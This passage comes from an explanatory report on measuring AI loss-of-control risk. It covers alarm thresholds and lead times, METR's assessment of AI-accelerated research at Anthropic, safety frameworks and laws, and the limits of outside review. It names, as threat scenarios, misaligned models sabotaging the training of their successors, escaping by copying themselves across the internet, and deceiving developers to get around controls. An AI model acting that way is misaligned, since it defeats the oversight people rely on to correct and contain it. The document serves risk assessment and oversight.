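A single score is most useful for ranking many systems for closer testing, or for tracking a trend with a fixed method. A profile is better for deciding what to do about a particular system, because it shows whether the operator should withdraw permissions, improve monitoring or retrain the model. It also shows when a condition that a scenario requires is missing, which an average can hide. In the invented example, an average of 0.6 does not show that A can hardly affect the physical world.

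When assessors publish a single score, they should put the profile and the formula next to it so that readers can apply a different formula. Even then, some readers will read too much into the score. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard, which displays the underlying evidence. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

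## Setting an alarm level and reporting the result

An alarm level has to be below the danger level because people need time to notice that an indicator has reached it, decide what to do, and do it. For an indicator that grows exponentially, the gap between the two levels converts directly into time:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ alarm level)

According to figures reported in November 2026, the time horizons of leading models double about every 3.6 months. If the alarm level is a quarter of the danger level, the horizon has to double twice to go from the alarm level to the danger level, which takes about 7.2 months at that rate.

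### How much warning a margin gives

Uncertainty about the danger level converts into time in the same way. Suppose experts think an escape becomes realistic at a time horizon somewhere between 160 hours, about a working month, and 1,600 hours. Nobody has established such a range, and a time horizon alone wouldn't show whether an escape was realistic. Systems with a 40-hour horizon would reach the lower end in 7.2 months and the upper end in about 19. In this example, experts who disagree tenfold about how much capability is dangerous disagree by only 12 months about when systems will have it.

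All these times halve if progress doubles in speed.

| Danger level ÷ alarm level | Lead time if the indicator doubles every 3.6 months | Lead time if it doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 16 | 14.4 months | 7.2 months |
| 40 | 19.2 months | 9.6 months |

To choose a margin, an assessor can start from the time a response takes. If a company tests its models every three months, an indicator could pass the alarm level almost three months before anyone measures it. If it then takes a month to analyse the results, a month to decide and four months to install new safeguards, the total is nine months. For an indicator that doubles every 3.6 months, that requires a margin of 2^(9 ÷ 3.6), or about 5.7. If progress is twice as fast, the required margin is the square of that, or 32.

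The alarm level should also allow for measurement error. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, the margin of 5.7 becomes about 11, and the alarm level for a danger level of 160 hours is about 14 hours. Leading models passed that level in the first half of 2026. Shortening the response is safer than raising the alarm level without changing anything else. If the company prepared its safeguards in advance and could install them in one month instead of four, the alarm level could rise to about 25 hours without reducing safety.

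Companies have found it hard to commit to a specific buffer. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, records that an early version called for a sixfold buffer. Anthropic dropped it in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. That reason is fair, but without a stated buffer, outsiders can't work out how much warning they would get.

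### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Lead times shrink if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The most detailed evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff studied the company from the inside for eleven weeks from mid-August. The team interviewed about 15 employees and analysed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

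They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
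| The same data under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or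 unreleased models.

The public can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so readers have to take that figure largely on trust.

METR's finding also isn't a reason to halve the 3.6-month doubling time, which comes from recent models and so already includes at least some of the speed-up. The right-hand column of the lead-time table shows what would happen if progress doubled in speed again.

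### Why doubled progress means much faster researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace of progress implies AI is multiplying researchers' work by much more than two. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a normal year multiplies each of these by three, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is equal to three normal years of improvement in methods (3³).

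Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally,

pace of better methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the pace with the same computing power for experiments therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. Both estimates are rough, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment.

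Kwa (2026), also at METR, had derived a lower bound from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that, if the newer code was as good and no more verbose, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

### How forecasters responded

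The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the group's most bullish member gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

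Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods extrapolate from Anthropic's own data or from METR's estimate for the same company. The revised forecast also depends partly on their existing model, which had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. They could not firmly explain why that model was wrong.

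Others had expected something like this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) is more surprised by people's surprise than by the result, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He adds that the scores could be interpreted as a single jump followed by normal progress if only public models are considered, but not once internal models are included. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause, though many people remain sceptical.

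Faster research gives people less time to test each generation of models before the next one arrives, though it is not itself a loss of control. It also means AI systems do more of the work on their successors, which gives a misaligned system more opportunities to interfere with how developers train and test those successors.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, which is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause and that progress will accelerate further.

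In August 2026, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

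On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that this was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, Anthropic had stated in its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

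It makes sense to act on expectations when the measurement is this uncertain. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two, if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Waiting until the whole interval is above two could take months, and the threshold would then give little or no warning. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than an expectation.

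In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold. Anyone concerned with passive loss of control needs a separate measure, such as the share of research decisions that people still check.

### What companies and laws do when a level is reached

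The main frameworks measure different things and attach different consequences to them.

| Framework | What it measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Whether widely trusted AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely; whether AI is automating or dramatically accelerating research | Risk reports every three to six months; for automated research, also stronger security and monitoring of all critical AI development |
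| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | AI self-improvement. "Critical" means a superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Whether AI has substantially accelerated AI progress or can automate a research team; whether a model is stealthy and aware enough to undermine human control | A review of the safety case before release; automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |
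| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Loss of control, as one of four named systemic risks. Companies define their own measurable risk tiers | If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it, restrict or withdraw the model, or not release it |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Incidents, including loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls | The developer reports to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

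The same evidence could set off one company's alarm but not another's. Progress at twice the earlier rate meets Anthropic's threshold, but OpenAI's "critical" level requires five times the 2024 rate. Google DeepMind writes "substantially" and gives no number. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm a fivefold rate, it would make as much progress in that time as it would in 20 months at the 2024 rate.

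California's law serves mainly to record harm. A model that copied itself across the internet without injuring anyone would not meet the law's definition of a loss-of-control incident, though the case might still count if the model had deceived its developer. The European code is better suited to early warning because it requires a safety margin, though each company chooses the size. Google DeepMind also runs early-warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level.

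Anthropic's policy now leaves much more to judgement when a threshold is met. The company used to commit to stop training if a model reached a given level and it could not be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors moved ahead quickly. Anthropic still commits to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

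Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and two of them revised the threshold for automated research. An assessor should name the version in force, because a company can avoid crossing a threshold by changing it. The July clarification may be reasonable, but readers need to know that Anthropic made it.

### False alarms and missed alarms

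An alarm can go off when there is no danger, or fail to go off when there is. Let *F* be the cost of acting unnecessarily, *M* the cost of failing to act in time, and *p* the probability of danger. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, people should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Even if the estimates are perfectly calibrated, about 99 of every 100 alarms raised at just over 1% will be false. People who commit to such a rule need to accept this in advance, or they will abandon it after the first few false alarms.

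The probability in the formula is an average over everything the assessor considers possible. For example, an assessor might see an 80% chance that the risk is 0.2%, and a 20% chance that a worrying theory is right and the risk is 6%. The average is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 6%, or about 1.4%, which is enough to act even though the most likely value is well below 1%.

The simple rule assumes that acting removes the danger completely. If acting prevents only a share *e* of the harm, the threshold becomes *F* ÷ (*F* + *e* × *M*). This allows several alarm levels, each with a different response. The figures below are invented, with *M* still at 99.

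| Response | Cost if unnecessary | Share of harm prevented | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every month instead of every quarter | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Withdraw agents' riskiest permissions | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Stop training and using the strongest models | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| The same, while competitors carry on | 10 | 10% | 50% |

The last two rows show why Anthropic objects to stopping alone. If rivals carry on, a pause prevents much less harm, so the probability must be far higher to justify one. But if every company reasons this way, none stops at 10%, even though all would be better off if they stopped together. This is a strong argument for an alarm level that binds all leading developers.

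A company bears most of the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed one. If a missed alarm does 99 times as much harm as a false one, a company that counted only a tenth of the harm from a missed alarm would wait until the probability passed 9%, instead of 1%. Someone other than the company should therefore set the alarm level, or at least check it.

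### Reading a verdict

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR published a review of that judgement in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR placed less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

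METR agreed with the "low" rating, but the most useful information is the reason for it. The rating rests on limited capability, so it stops being valid as capability grows, and each new model needs a fresh judgement. A rating based on safeguards that worked equally well against stronger models could remain valid through several new releases.

Anthropic's report covers models as of 15 July 2026. By 5 December, 143 days later, an indicator that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown about 2.5 times. METR did not estimate how far the July models were from being dangerous. If the dangerous level was four times the July level, the indicator would still have to grow 1.6 times after 5 December to reach it, which would take about two and a half months at the same rate.

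A rating can also state in advance which later models it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early example, in which Anthropic argued that its "very low" rating for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This is more informative than an expiry date alone, because a much stronger model could arrive a week after the rating is issued.

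A reviewer can agree with a report's conclusion without being convinced by its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low. But it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence, which included a staff survey where Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

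A well-placed alarm should go off while the risk is still low, so a model can cross the threshold and still pose a low risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

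### What outside reviewers can see

Redactions can hide bad news or good news, so readers shouldn't assume the missing evidence resembles the published evidence. In the October review, examples withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz thinks METR implies in the November assessment that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published figures do.

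METR could not publish the redacted material, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. This lets readers see which conclusions they can check and which they have to take METR's word for.

How far readers can trust the reviewer's word depends on how independent the reviewer is. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models for the assessment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on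 it.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company, assess whether the redactions are reasonable. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. The November statement was about expected progress, not a particular model, so it is unclear which models, if any, now require a review.

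Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full METR report. Legislators could then see evidence that Anthropic is unwilling to show competitors, and the reviewer would not depend on the company's permission. Legislators would need technical advisers, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A checklist for the report

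An assessment should include enough detail for a reader to repeat the reasoning and see how the result would change if they disagreed with one step.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The definition of loss of control, and which forms and scenarios the assessment covers | "Active loss of control through escape or sabotage. We did not assess gradual dependence on AI." |
| Date | When the evidence ends, when the report appeared and when the verdict expires | "Evidence to 15 July. Valid for three months or until the next major model, whichever comes first." |
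| Systems covered | Every model, including internal ones, with its permissions and its least supervised uses | "Two public models and one internal model. The internal model can start new servers without approval." |
| Indicators | Each value with its uncertainty, the test version and any sign that the model recognised the test | "Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8; 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses)." |
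| Rule of combination | The formula or panel procedure, the separate results and what other reasonable rules would give | "Lowest indicator within each scenario, then the highest scenario. An average would reverse the ranking of two models." |
| Outside checks | Who checked what, who paid, what they could not see and whether redactions affected their conclusions | "Reviewers read all test logs but not the training data. They disagreed with our estimate of how much monitoring catches." |
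| What would change the verdict | The alarm level for each indicator, the lead time it gives, and who must do what when the indicator reaches it | "If monitors catch fewer than 80% of staged cases, the head of security withdraws the agents' write permissions within 24 hours." |
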